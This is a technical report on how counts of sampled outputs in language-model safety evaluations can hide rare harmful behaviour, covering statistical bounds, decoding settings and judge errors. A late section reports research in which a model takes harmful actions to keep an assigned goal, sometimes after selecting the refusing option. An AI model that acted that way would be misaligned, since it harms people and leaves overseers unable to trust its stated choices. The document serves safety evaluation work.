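# When sampled-output evaluations hide shifts in a model's underlying probabilities

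## What is the difference between what a model says and how probable it was?

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a piece of text is. Other software then picks a continuation at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Safety testers mostly look at the answers. Their usual test is a behavioural evaluation, in which they give the model a chosen set of prompts (questions or instructions) and count how many outputs show some behaviour, such as giving instructions for a weapon. The count is only a rough estimate of the underlying probabilities. A test of a hundred answers will usually find no cases of a behaviour, whether it occurs once in a thousand answers or once in a million.

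Developers use such counts in safety cases when they argue that a model is safe to release. In a safety case, a developer reasons step by step from evidence to the conclusion that using a system for a particular purpose, in a particular setting, carries an acceptably low risk. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that it needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases so far for relying on the developer's failure to find problems at release, and too little on how the developer built the system. A count of zero in a behavioural evaluation is an example of such a failure to find problems.

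### From tokens to whole answers

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the answer so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

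Each of these probabilities is conditional on everything before it, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Such a product shrinks quickly as an answer gets longer. If an answer is 200 tokens long and every token had a probability of 0.8, the whole answer had a probability of $0.8^{200}$, or about 4 in $10^{20}$. Nearly every long answer is extremely improbable as an exact string of words, just as any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is.

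Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum. For the answer above, the total log-probability is 200 × ln 0.8 = −44.6. This report uses natural logarithms throughout, so a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7, and a difference of 2.3 means a factor of ten. The log scale also gives proportional changes the same weight whether the probabilities are small or large. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds 4.6, the same as a rise from one in a hundred to certainty.

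It is easy to compute the probability of one given text, but infeasible to list the probabilities of all possible texts. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more possible 18-token answers than atoms in the observable universe. So in practice people learn about the distribution by sampling from it.

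### Decoding settings

Decoding settings are the rules that turn token probabilities into text. Suppose a prompt asks for something harmful and the model's answer can start with only three tokens: "I" with probability 0.90, "Sorry" with 0.09 and "Sure" with 0.01. The first two open refusals ("I can't help with that") and the third opens a compliant answer. This example is simplified, but it has some basis in how a real model behaves. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, and found that in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, "I" opens the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers.

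Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it produces "I" every time. Temperature is a number $T$ that divides all the logits before they become probabilities, which amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, a temperature below 1 sharpens it, and "temperature 0" is another name for greedy decoding. Cut-offs drop the unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

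| Setting | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Temperature 2 | 70.3% | 22.2% | 7.4% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0 |

The model is the same in every row, but the probability of "Sure" goes from zero to more than 7 in 100. Something similar happens with real models. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven open models refuse under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each at temperature 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the samples were still coherent refusals. But for between 14.5% and 38% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten was a coherent answer that did not refuse. Temperature 2.0 is a harsh test, at the top of the range that the UK AI Security Institute documents for its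 evaluation software. Still, an output's probability means little unless the sampling settings are specified.

### What counts as the behaviour

Nobody evaluating a model cares about the probability of one exact string of harmful text, since a slightly different wording would do the same damage. A behaviour is better thought of as a set: all the outputs that a judge would flag. The judge may be a trained classifier, a second language model or a person. Write $h(y, x) = 1$ if the judge flags answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $h(y, x) = 0$ if it does not. The behaviour probability is then the total probability of the flagged set:

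$$P_B(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, h(y, x)$$

In the three-token example at temperature 1, if answers that open with "Sure" are harmful 80% of the time and other answers never are, the behaviour probability is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity query-risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability, and points out that it is continuous and can change without changing the yes or no that a single output gives. The definition also applies to harmless outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum to study how often a model trained on children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. The paper notes that if the flagged set has a small enough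 probability, an estimate from ordinary sampling will almost certainly be zero.

The judge decides which outputs count as the behaviour, so the behaviour's probability depends on the judge. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores harmfulness in five steps from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. A different threshold would have given different probabilities for the same model. Judges also disagree with one another. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran two popular judges over more than five million outputs and found a gap of up to 25% between them for some attack methods. Even a good judge can hide changes in rare behaviours. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, every probability it measures will be at least about one in a thousand, and a true rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand would go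 unnoticed.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The definition still applies if $y$ includes both the reasoning and the answer. Angell and colleagues give a version in which the judge reads only the final answer, so the behaviour probability is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to a flagged answer.

### Rare outputs and rare prompts

If a behaviour shows up once in a million responses across all of a model's use, every prompt may carry a one-in-a-million chance of it, or one prompt in a million may trigger it every time and the rest never. The average is the same in both cases: $\sum_x D(x)\,P_B(x) = 10^{-6}$, where $D(x)$ is the share of prompts that are $x$ and $P_B(x)$ is the probability of the behaviour on $x$. But the two cases need different tests. Sampling several million responses to one ordinary prompt would very probably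 expose the behaviour in the first case, but would miss it in the second unless the tester happened to pick a triggering prompt. A greedy test can find the behaviour in the second case but not in the first.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs that are rare only because the prompts that produce them are rare. They ran small models on randomly generated inputs at temperature 0, so each input had exactly one output. They asked what share of inputs would make a model output a particular token, and chose tokens for which the share was between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand. To measure the true shares, they had to run each model on about four billion inputs per input distribution.

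Angell and colleagues instead held the prompts fixed, at 313 plainly harmful requests with no trick wording, and drew 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Some of that increase may be judge error, since Beyer and colleagues warn that every extra sample is another chance for the judge to flag a harmless answer, but probably not all of it. Real behaviours usually mix the two kinds of rarity. Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording of a request can change its behaviour probability by several orders of magnitude.

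Most evaluations look for failures by trying different prompts, and Angell and colleagues say that existing work samples only one or a few outputs from each. Beyer and colleagues report that greedy decoding is the dominant setup in research on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), and that the common test sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Evaluations then report rates across prompts. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had. Putting a fixed budget into more prompts is reasonable because harmful requests come in many kinds, and a new prompt can test a kind that a second answer to an old prompt would not.

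One draw per prompt does lose information, though. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. The judge's label (refuse, partly comply or comply) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, it changed for 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding differences and noise in the judge. The unstable prompts were mostly borderline cases, and requests for copyrighted text were the least stable by far. Larsen's result therefore concerns behaviours that are fairly common on the prompts tested, which a few extra samples will reveal, and the test would not have detected a behaviour with a probability of one in a hundred thousand.

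### A shift that the greedy answer does not show

The odds of one token against another are the ratio of their probabilities, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, which equals the difference between the two logits. Take a prompt with just two possible first tokens, one opening a safe answer and one a harmful answer, and let the safe token lead by 12 in log-odds. The harmful token then has a probability of

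$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{12}} \approx 0.000006,$$

about 6 in a million. Now suppose that further training narrows the lead from 12 to 6. The probability becomes $1/(1 + e^{6})$, about 2.5 in a thousand, which is some 400 times higher.

The greedy answer is the same before and after. The safe token still has a probability of 99.75%, and greedy decoding would keep producing it until the harmful token reached 50%. Sampling a hundred answers does not help much, since about 78% of the time none of them would have a harmful opening. This is a hidden shift, a change in a behaviour's probability that is too small to show in an evaluation's counts. Over a million such prompts, the number of harmful openings would rise from about 6 to about 2,500.

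Decoding settings can hide the shift further. Temperature divides log-odds, so a temperature of 0.5 turns the new lead of 6 back into 12, and the changed model sampled at 0.5 looks just like the old one sampled at 1. With top-p at 0.95, the probability of sampling the harmful token is exactly zero both before and after the change.

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) measures a margin of this kind. It pools the first-token logits of common refusal openers, such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", does the same for openers like "Sure" and "Certainly", and takes the difference. It reports behaviour separately, measured by running a harm classifier over full answers, and notes that control over the margin does not imply control over the behaviour. This also applies to the two-token example, because an answer that starts with "Sure" can turn into a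 refusal a sentence later. Beyer and colleagues note that models sometimes do this even after an attack has forced a whole compliant opening. An answer that departs from the usual refusal opening may also still be a refusal. When Howard and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 2 on prompts it refuses under greedy decoding, 43% of the answers departed from the greedy wording within four tokens, and about half of those refused in other words.

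## How large a rise can a count of sampled outputs miss?

Suppose a model shows some behaviour with probability $p$ on a prompt, and a tester draws $n$ independent answers to it. The probability that none of them shows the behaviour is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, a test of 100 answers finds nothing about 90% of the time. Finding nothing is therefore evidence only against values of $p$ that would make that result unlikely.

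### What zero failures can rule out

Statisticians usually draw the line for "surprising" at 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives the exact upper bound at 95% confidence:

$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, often called the rule of three, works because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The exact formula is the zero-count case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard interval for a proportion. With $x$ failures instead of none, the upper bound is the value of $U$ at which $x$ or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

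$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} U^k (1-U)^{n-k} = 0.05$$

| Samples, all clean | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n | Rise from 1 in 1,000,000 still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 29,500-fold |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 2,990-fold |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | 300-fold |
| 100,000 | 0.002996% | 0.003% | 30-fold |

Some papers use a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses one, and with no failures its formula gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n at 95% confidence.

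The 95% means that if the true probability were $U$ or higher, a clean result would occur at most 5% of the time. It is a property of the method, so it doesn't imply a 95% chance that the model's probability is below $U$. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the bound to false alarms from detectors of AI-written text, makes this point and adds that the samples must be independent and that the tester must fix $n$ in advance, because stopping when the count looks good requires a different method.

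Repeated answers to one prompt meet the second condition, but the bound then holds only for that prompt. A bound on the average over many prompts requires drawing prompts at random from the ones that matter. Tests often don't do this. *Mind the GAP* (2026) studied whether AI agents that are safe in their text also use software tools safely. It ran each configuration three times and pooled the results, noting that the three runs are correlated because they share a scenario. When it kept only one run of each configuration, 13 of the 16 statistically significant differences remained significant.

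### A hundredfold rise

Suppose that further training raises a behaviour's probability from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. A test of 1,000 samples would find no failures 99.9% of the time before the training and 90.5% of the time afterwards. Over a billion queries with these average probabilities, the expected number of failures rises from 1,000 to 100,000.

A test with no failures is only weak evidence for the lower probability. Someone who thought the two probabilities equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a 47.5% chance afterwards. A single failure, however, would multiply the odds in favour of the higher probability by about 90.

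Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this kind of comparison between a given harm rate and half that rate. The test has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. If the given rate is 1%, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If it is 1 in 10,000, the odds shift by less than 3%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare ones.

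Kaur also argues that below a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000, no feasible benchmark could shift these odds even by a factor of two. This assumes that a feasible benchmark has at most 100,000 independent trials. Short answers from small models take so little compute that an evaluation can go well beyond this limit. Angell and colleagues drew more than three million from each of five models. For agent tasks that run for hours, 100,000 trials would be a very large number.

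A tester needs 29,956 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when the failure probability is 1 in 10,000. At the old probability of 1 in 1,000,000, a test of that size would produce a failure only about 3% of the time. So about 30,000 samples are enough to detect the hundredfold rise, if the tester already knows the old probability.

### Comparing two models

The tester usually does not know how low the old model's probability was. Showing that it was at most one in a million would take about three million samples, with the tested output appearing in none of them.

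The alternative is to sample both models equally and compare the counts, but then chance affects both counts. If the models are the same, each failure is equally likely to come from either. Four failures would all come from the new model one time in 16, and five would one time in 32. Meeting the 5% standard therefore takes at least five failures from the new model and none from the old, whereas one failure was enough when the old probability was known.

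*AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a way to check whether a new version of an AI agent has got worse, gives a formula for the number of samples needed from each version:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two probabilities, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the accepted chances of a false alarm and of missing a real change, and $z$ is the matching point on the normal curve. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 5%, the first factor is 10.8. For the hundredfold rise, the formula gives about 112,000 samples from each model. The formula's approximation is rough when failures are so few, and an exact calculation gives a little under 100,000. Either way, the comparison needs about 200,000 samples in total instead of 30,000.

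Smaller changes take more samples to detect. A doubling from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 325,000 samples from each model. For more common behaviours, too, detecting a change takes far more samples than bounding a rate. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to bound a harm rate at 1%, but by the formula above, detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 6,400 samples from each of two models.

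Many published comparisons are far smaller than this. *Mind the GAP* had about 252 samples per model and condition, and could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 percentage points. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested whether training a model on its own outputs made it less safe. The change was about 10 percentage points, but the smallest change its prompts could reliably detect was about 11, so it drew no conclusion about whether the training had damaged safety. A rise from one in a million to one in a hundred would be too small for either test to detect.

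Comparing two training methods adds another source of chance, because the same training data can produce different models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model on the same harmless instructions with five different random seeds. After four passes through the data, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Sampling noise accounts for some of that spread. Drawing more answers from one trained model would reduce the noise but not the differences between training runs, so a claim about a training method needs several runs.

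### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, and their results show how much harmful output a single answer per prompt can miss. The table gives the results for all five open models they tested, each of which had safety training.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
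|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column shows the percentage of requests for which the judge flagged at least one answer out of 10,000. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was 74%. A request with one flagged answer counts the same as a request with 5,000, so the 74% is neither the share of answers that were harmful nor the chance that a user who asks once will get a harmful answer.

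"At least one in 10,000" is therefore not a rate, and it can rank models in the opposite order from how often they give harmful answers in ordinary use. Suppose that, for each of 10 requests, model A has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a harmful answer, and that it never gives one to the other 90. Model B has a 1 in 5,000 chance on each of the 100 requests. With 10,000 samples per request, A gives at least one harmful answer to 10% of the requests and B to about 86%. But if users send a million queries spread evenly over the 100 requests, A gives about 1,000 harmful answers and B about 200.

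Something like this may explain a reversal that Angell and colleagues found. With fewer samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to a smaller share of the requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond 1,000 samples per request its share was larger. Llama may have more requests with a very small chance of a harmful answer, and Qwen more with a moderate chance. Which model is safer then depends on the threat. The right-hand column matters for an attacker who can ask thousands of times and recognise a useful answer, while the average probability matters more when a million people each ask once.

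Even 10,000 samples give only a rough estimate of the probability that a single request gets a harmful answer. If one answer is harmful, the two-sided 95% interval for that probability runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. If ten are harmful, it runs from 4.8 to 18.4 in 10,000, though Angell and colleagues print the upper end ten times too low. If none are harmful, the probability could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the one-sided 95% bound. This is partly why Angell and colleagues went on to develop an estimator that needs fewer samples.

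### Greedy and low-temperature tests

Testers often choose greedy decoding because it makes results easier to repeat. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), for example, tested 14 models and set the temperature to 0 where possible to reduce sampling variance. But greedy decoding also removes rare behaviours from the outputs.

A low temperature has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose a harmful answer depends on one choice between two tokens, and the harmful token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.7, its probability is about 1 in 520,000. A developer who tests at 0.7 and deploys at 1 would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50. Nazeri and colleagues had the same model answer the same prompt at two temperatures, and found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

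In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) compare greedy answers with batches of eight sampled answers to harmful requests. They report that Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answer was harmful for 6% of the prompts, while at least one of its eight sampled answers was harmful for 32%. The corresponding figures are 3% and 28% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and 60% and 75% for Phi-2, an older small model. These numbers deserve less weight than those of Angell and colleagues because, according to the table's caption, they come from "our simulations".

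These figures also do not show that one sampled answer is riskier than the greedy one. If 32% of batches of eight contain a harmful answer, as few as 4% of individual answers could be harmful, which is below the greedy figure of 6%. Much of the reported gap may come from sampling eight answers instead of one.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that more of the risk is hidden in more capable models. Even taken at face value, their table supports this only weakly. In the five models with the lowest greedy rates, the gap between greedy and sampled results stays between 25 and 27 percentage points. The gap does grow as a share of the total, but that happens whenever the greedy rate falls and the gap stays the same.

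Temperature does not always matter much. Fraser and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models at temperatures 0 and 0.7. The Llama-based models were more harmful on average at 0.7, but the Mistral-based ones showed no clear difference. Many of these models complied with a large share of the requests even at temperature 0, so the result is weak evidence about behaviours that a model almost never shows.

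A test can also overstate risk if the deployed system uses a cut-off that the test omits. For example, if every harmful answer has to begin with a token of probability 1 in 5,000, a top-p setting of 0.95 will normally drop that token. The harmful answers could then appear in the test but not in deployment.

An answer can be rare without containing any rare token. Suppose a harmful answer requires the model to take the less likely of two options five times in a row, with a 16% chance each time. Its probability is about 1 in 10,000. Top-p sampling at 0.95 doesn't reduce it, because the likelier option covers only 84% and so the cut-off keeps both. In Howard and colleagues' temperature experiments, which used a fixed cut-off scheme for each model, sampling still turned some refusals under greedy decoding into coherent answers that did not refuse.

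The test should therefore use the settings of the deployed system. If customers can choose their own settings, it should include the riskiest ones available to them.

### The judge's error floor

So far the calculations have assumed a perfect judge. If a judge catches a share $s$ of the real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless answers, the rate it reports is

$$s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

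When $p$ is much smaller than $f$, nearly everything the judge flags is a mistake.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) measured how often this happens. It compared several judges' labels with human labels on 1,040 responses that two Llama models gave to attack prompts. People labelled 48 harmful and 992 harmless.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed, of 48 | Harmless responses flagged, of 992 | False-positive rate |
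|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Matching of set phrases | 7 | 27 | 2.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 4.5% |

At the lowest of these false-positive rates, the judge would wrongly flag about 600 of 100,000 answers, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 25 in either direction. The hundredfold rise adds about ten real cases, of which this judge would catch five or six. By the formula for comparing two models, detecting the rise would take more than 13 million samples from each, even with a judge that caught every real case. That figure also assumes that the false-positive rate is exactly the same for both models, and taking more samples cannot correct for a difference between the two rates.

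Missed harmful responses also weaken a clean result. The HarmBench classifier caught 27 of the 48 harmful responses. If it catches the same share elsewhere, a count of zero supports a bound of about 5.3/n instead of 3/n. A different scoring threshold can also look like a change in the model. On one judge's scale from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a harm rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3% for the same responses. Counts from two models are comparable only if both were scored with the same judge and threshold.

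Judging errors matter even more when the measure is "at least one harmful answer". If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a prompt that never produces a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people re-examined 6,642 outputs that the StrongREJECT judge, which Angell and colleagues used, had flagged as harmful. They agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts.) The paper identifies Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, as especially likely to be affected by the judge's mistakes.

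The 22% does not apply directly to Angell and colleagues' results, because most of the methods that produced the re-examined outputs were attacks, which can distort a model's answers and make them harder to judge. Angell and colleagues used plain requests. Their data also limit how often the judge could have wrongly flagged an answer. Olmo-3-7B had no flagged answers for 82.1% of the requests. If the judge were equally likely to err on every request, its false-positive rate on Olmo's answers could be at most about 2 in 100,000, far below the rates in the table above. At that rate, false positives would explain at most 17.9 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0 percentage points. However, errors could cluster on a few requests, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a judge's accuracy varies from model to model, so the share of Llama's figure due to false positives remains uncertain.

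The most direct remedy is to have people read every flagged output. At a false-positive rate of 0.6%, they would have to read about 600 outputs per 100,000 samples, which is feasible. But they would not see the cases that the judge missed, and they would make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirmed one false flag in 20, the floor would drop from 6 in 1,000 to 3 in 10,000, which is still three times the probability after the hundredfold rise.

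## Can the probability of a behaviour be read directly from log-probabilities?

Counting sampled outputs is a slow way to estimate token probabilities that the model already computes. Anyone who can run a model and see its logits can give it any text, as if the model had written it, and read off the probability of every token. These values have no sampling noise, and a probability of one in a trillion is as easy to read as one in ten. But a safety tester wants the probability of a behaviour, and a behaviour covers a vast number of texts.

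### Scoring one chosen text

*JET* (2026) computes the log-probability of each token of a supplied answer in this way, and the sum is the log-probability of the whole answer. Researchers call the method teacher forcing because at every step the model continues from the supplied text rather than from its own output. One pass through the model yields the logits for all positions, so scoring a long answer takes much less time than generating one.

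*JET* applies no temperature and no cut-off, so its scores describe a model sampled at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. If the deployed system uses other settings, the tester has to apply them to the probabilities at each position.

An early suggestion for forecasting dangerous behaviour was to turn it into a multiple-choice question and track the log-probability of the alarming answer from one model to the next. A steady rise could give a warning long before any model picked that answer. Supporters wanted hundreds of questions for each behaviour, since any one question might be unrepresentative. Sceptics replied that a flat trend would still prove little, because the questions might fail to elicit the behaviour.

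Another option is to score a complete harmful answer, but the probability of a single text greatly understates the probability of the behaviour. Suppose a harmful answer has 10,000 possible phrasings, each with a probability of 1 in a billion. Together they have a probability of 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the score of each one. Real answers have far more possible phrasings. The 200-token answer in the earlier example was ordinary, yet it scored about 4 in $10^{20}$. The absolute score of a long text is therefore a very poor measure of how likely the behaviour is.

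Changes in the score are more useful, but they can also mislead. If further training makes a model's style chattier, a fixed harmful text in the old style might become a hundred times less probable while harmful answers in the new style become ten times more common overall. Scoring many texts helps only if some of them resemble what the changed model would write. Forecasts that rely on fixed-text scores have the same weakness.

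For very short answers, a tester can list nearly all the phrasings and add up their probabilities. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) labels a harmless task and a harmful one "heads" and "tails", and computes the probability that the model's text continues with each word, counting several capitalisations. In the Llama, Qwen and OLMo models, the spellings it left out accounted for less than 8% of the probability in every condition, and typically about 1%.

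Adding up the probabilities of equivalent tokens matters even when the answers are single letters. Suppose "B" has a probability of 0.30, "A" 0.28, "a" 0.20 and "b" 0.05. The most likely answer is A, with a total of 0.48 to B's 0.35, even though "B" is the most likely single token. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports many cases in which combining equivalent tokens changed the top answer.

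### Option letters and written answers

A harmful plan can be phrased in too many ways to list, so testers often measure the probability of a multiple-choice option letter instead. This works only if that probability reflects what the model would write or do.

Some early evidence favoured reading probabilities directly. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tested models' knowledge of English both by reading the probabilities of words and sentences and by asking the model about them, for example which word was most likely to come next. Direct reading generally did as well or better, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. But the study compared probabilities with a model's reports about them, so it does not test whether the probability of an option letter matches a written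 answer.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether first-token probabilities match a model's full answer, using six open chat models and 414 survey questions on public issues. For each question, it compared the option with the most likely first token to the option the model chose in its full greedy answer. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat and in 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Instructing the models to start with a letter reduced the mismatch for most of them but did not remove it.

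Refusals caused much of the disagreement. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in one exam subject, moral scenarios, while its first-token probabilities still favoured one answer or another. This kind of error is serious in a safety test, because the score would record a choice between two actions when the model declines to choose. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers also changed less than first-token scores when questions were reworded.

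Later work found similar instability in newer models. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open models imitate survey respondents. They presented the options as words or as letters, in the original or reversed order, then measured agreement across the four versions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 using first-token probabilities and 0.76 when the models wrote freely and then classified their own text. Predicting how people vote is very different from testing safety, but an option score that changes with the order of the options is a poor measure for both.

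Such failures can happen when the model is about to write something other than one of the options. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, studied a prompt that quotes a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asks how many out of 100 readers would answer correctly, and permits only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the token "A" a probability of almost exactly 1 because it was answering the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion.

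Scoring software usually discards everything outside the permitted options and rescales the rest to add up to one, so this small amount of probability became a normal-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.49 (AUC measures ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers then started the model's answer with a prefill, which is text the model must continue. With the prefill "Out of 100 such readers, about", most of the probability typically moved onto the permitted numbers, and the AUC rose to 0.62.

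Rescaling can mislead safety testers by giving a harmful option a score of 20% when the model would write it once in a trillion answers. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the options' probabilities before rescaling, checking which token is most likely overall, and reading the model's unrestricted output. Testers should also check that the options begin with different tokens. On one model, all the permitted numbers began with the same token, so a first-token score could not distinguish between them.

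A score can be useful even when the words it compares hold a tiny share of the probability. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" typically held less than 1 in 10 million of the probability, yet the ratio between them ranked the models' correct trivia answers above the wrong ones with an AUC of 0.86. Researchers can tell whether a particular score works only by comparing it with the outcome of interest.

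For harmful actions, that comparison comes from Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, conflicts in which it could keep an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. A short prompt offered the two courses of action as option letters. The researchers then placed one of the letters in the transcript as the model's answer and asked it to act by calling a software tool. After the harmful letter, it took the harmful action about 98% of the time, and after the refusing letter about 3%. If $w$ is the probability of the harmful letter, the overall probability of a harmful action is then

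$$p \approx 0.034 + 0.947\,w.$$

This formula fits the data closely over 252 conflicts, but its constant term makes option letters a poor guide to rare behaviours. If $w$ were one in a million, the formula would still give a harmful-action rate of 3.4%, nearly all of it from cases where the model chose to refuse and then acted harmfully anyway. If $w$ rose a hundredfold, the first two digits of that rate would not change. The probability of the letter is close to the probability of the action only when the letter is fairly likely.

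The agreement also depends on the narrow format. For 94 of the conflicts, Jaipersaud and Creager wrote fictional scenarios and varied how the model had to respond. They also built a simulated mailbox, in which the model acts over several turns.

| How the model meets the conflict | Share resolved harmfully |
|---|---|
| Scenario, option letter read from probabilities | 37.5% |
| Scenario, next action written in a sentence | 47.8% |
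| Scenario, next action given as a tool call | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, harmful action stated in the prompt | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, model must work out the harmful action | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, model must also find the facts | 2.8% |

The conflicts are the same in every row. The last figure is low mainly because 84% of those runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal, so it is not evidence that the model had become more cautious.

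Option scores did better at ranking the conflicts. Adding the fictional scenario lowered the log-odds of the harmful letter by about 7.5 (dividing the odds by roughly 1,900), but the conflicts stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.69. A tester could reasonably use option letters to choose which conflicts to put through expensive agent tests. Using them to track one model through training, as some fine-tuning studies do with first tokens, also assumes that the score and the behaviour change together, which an experiment on a single fixed model cannot test.

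### Adding up a tree of continuations

A tester can use the model to generate texts instead of choosing them in advance. All possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch is a token with a known probability, and the probability of a path is the product of its branches' probabilities. If a tester could judge every answer in the tree, adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones would give the exact probability of the behaviour. The full tree is far too large for this, so practical methods explore a small part of it.

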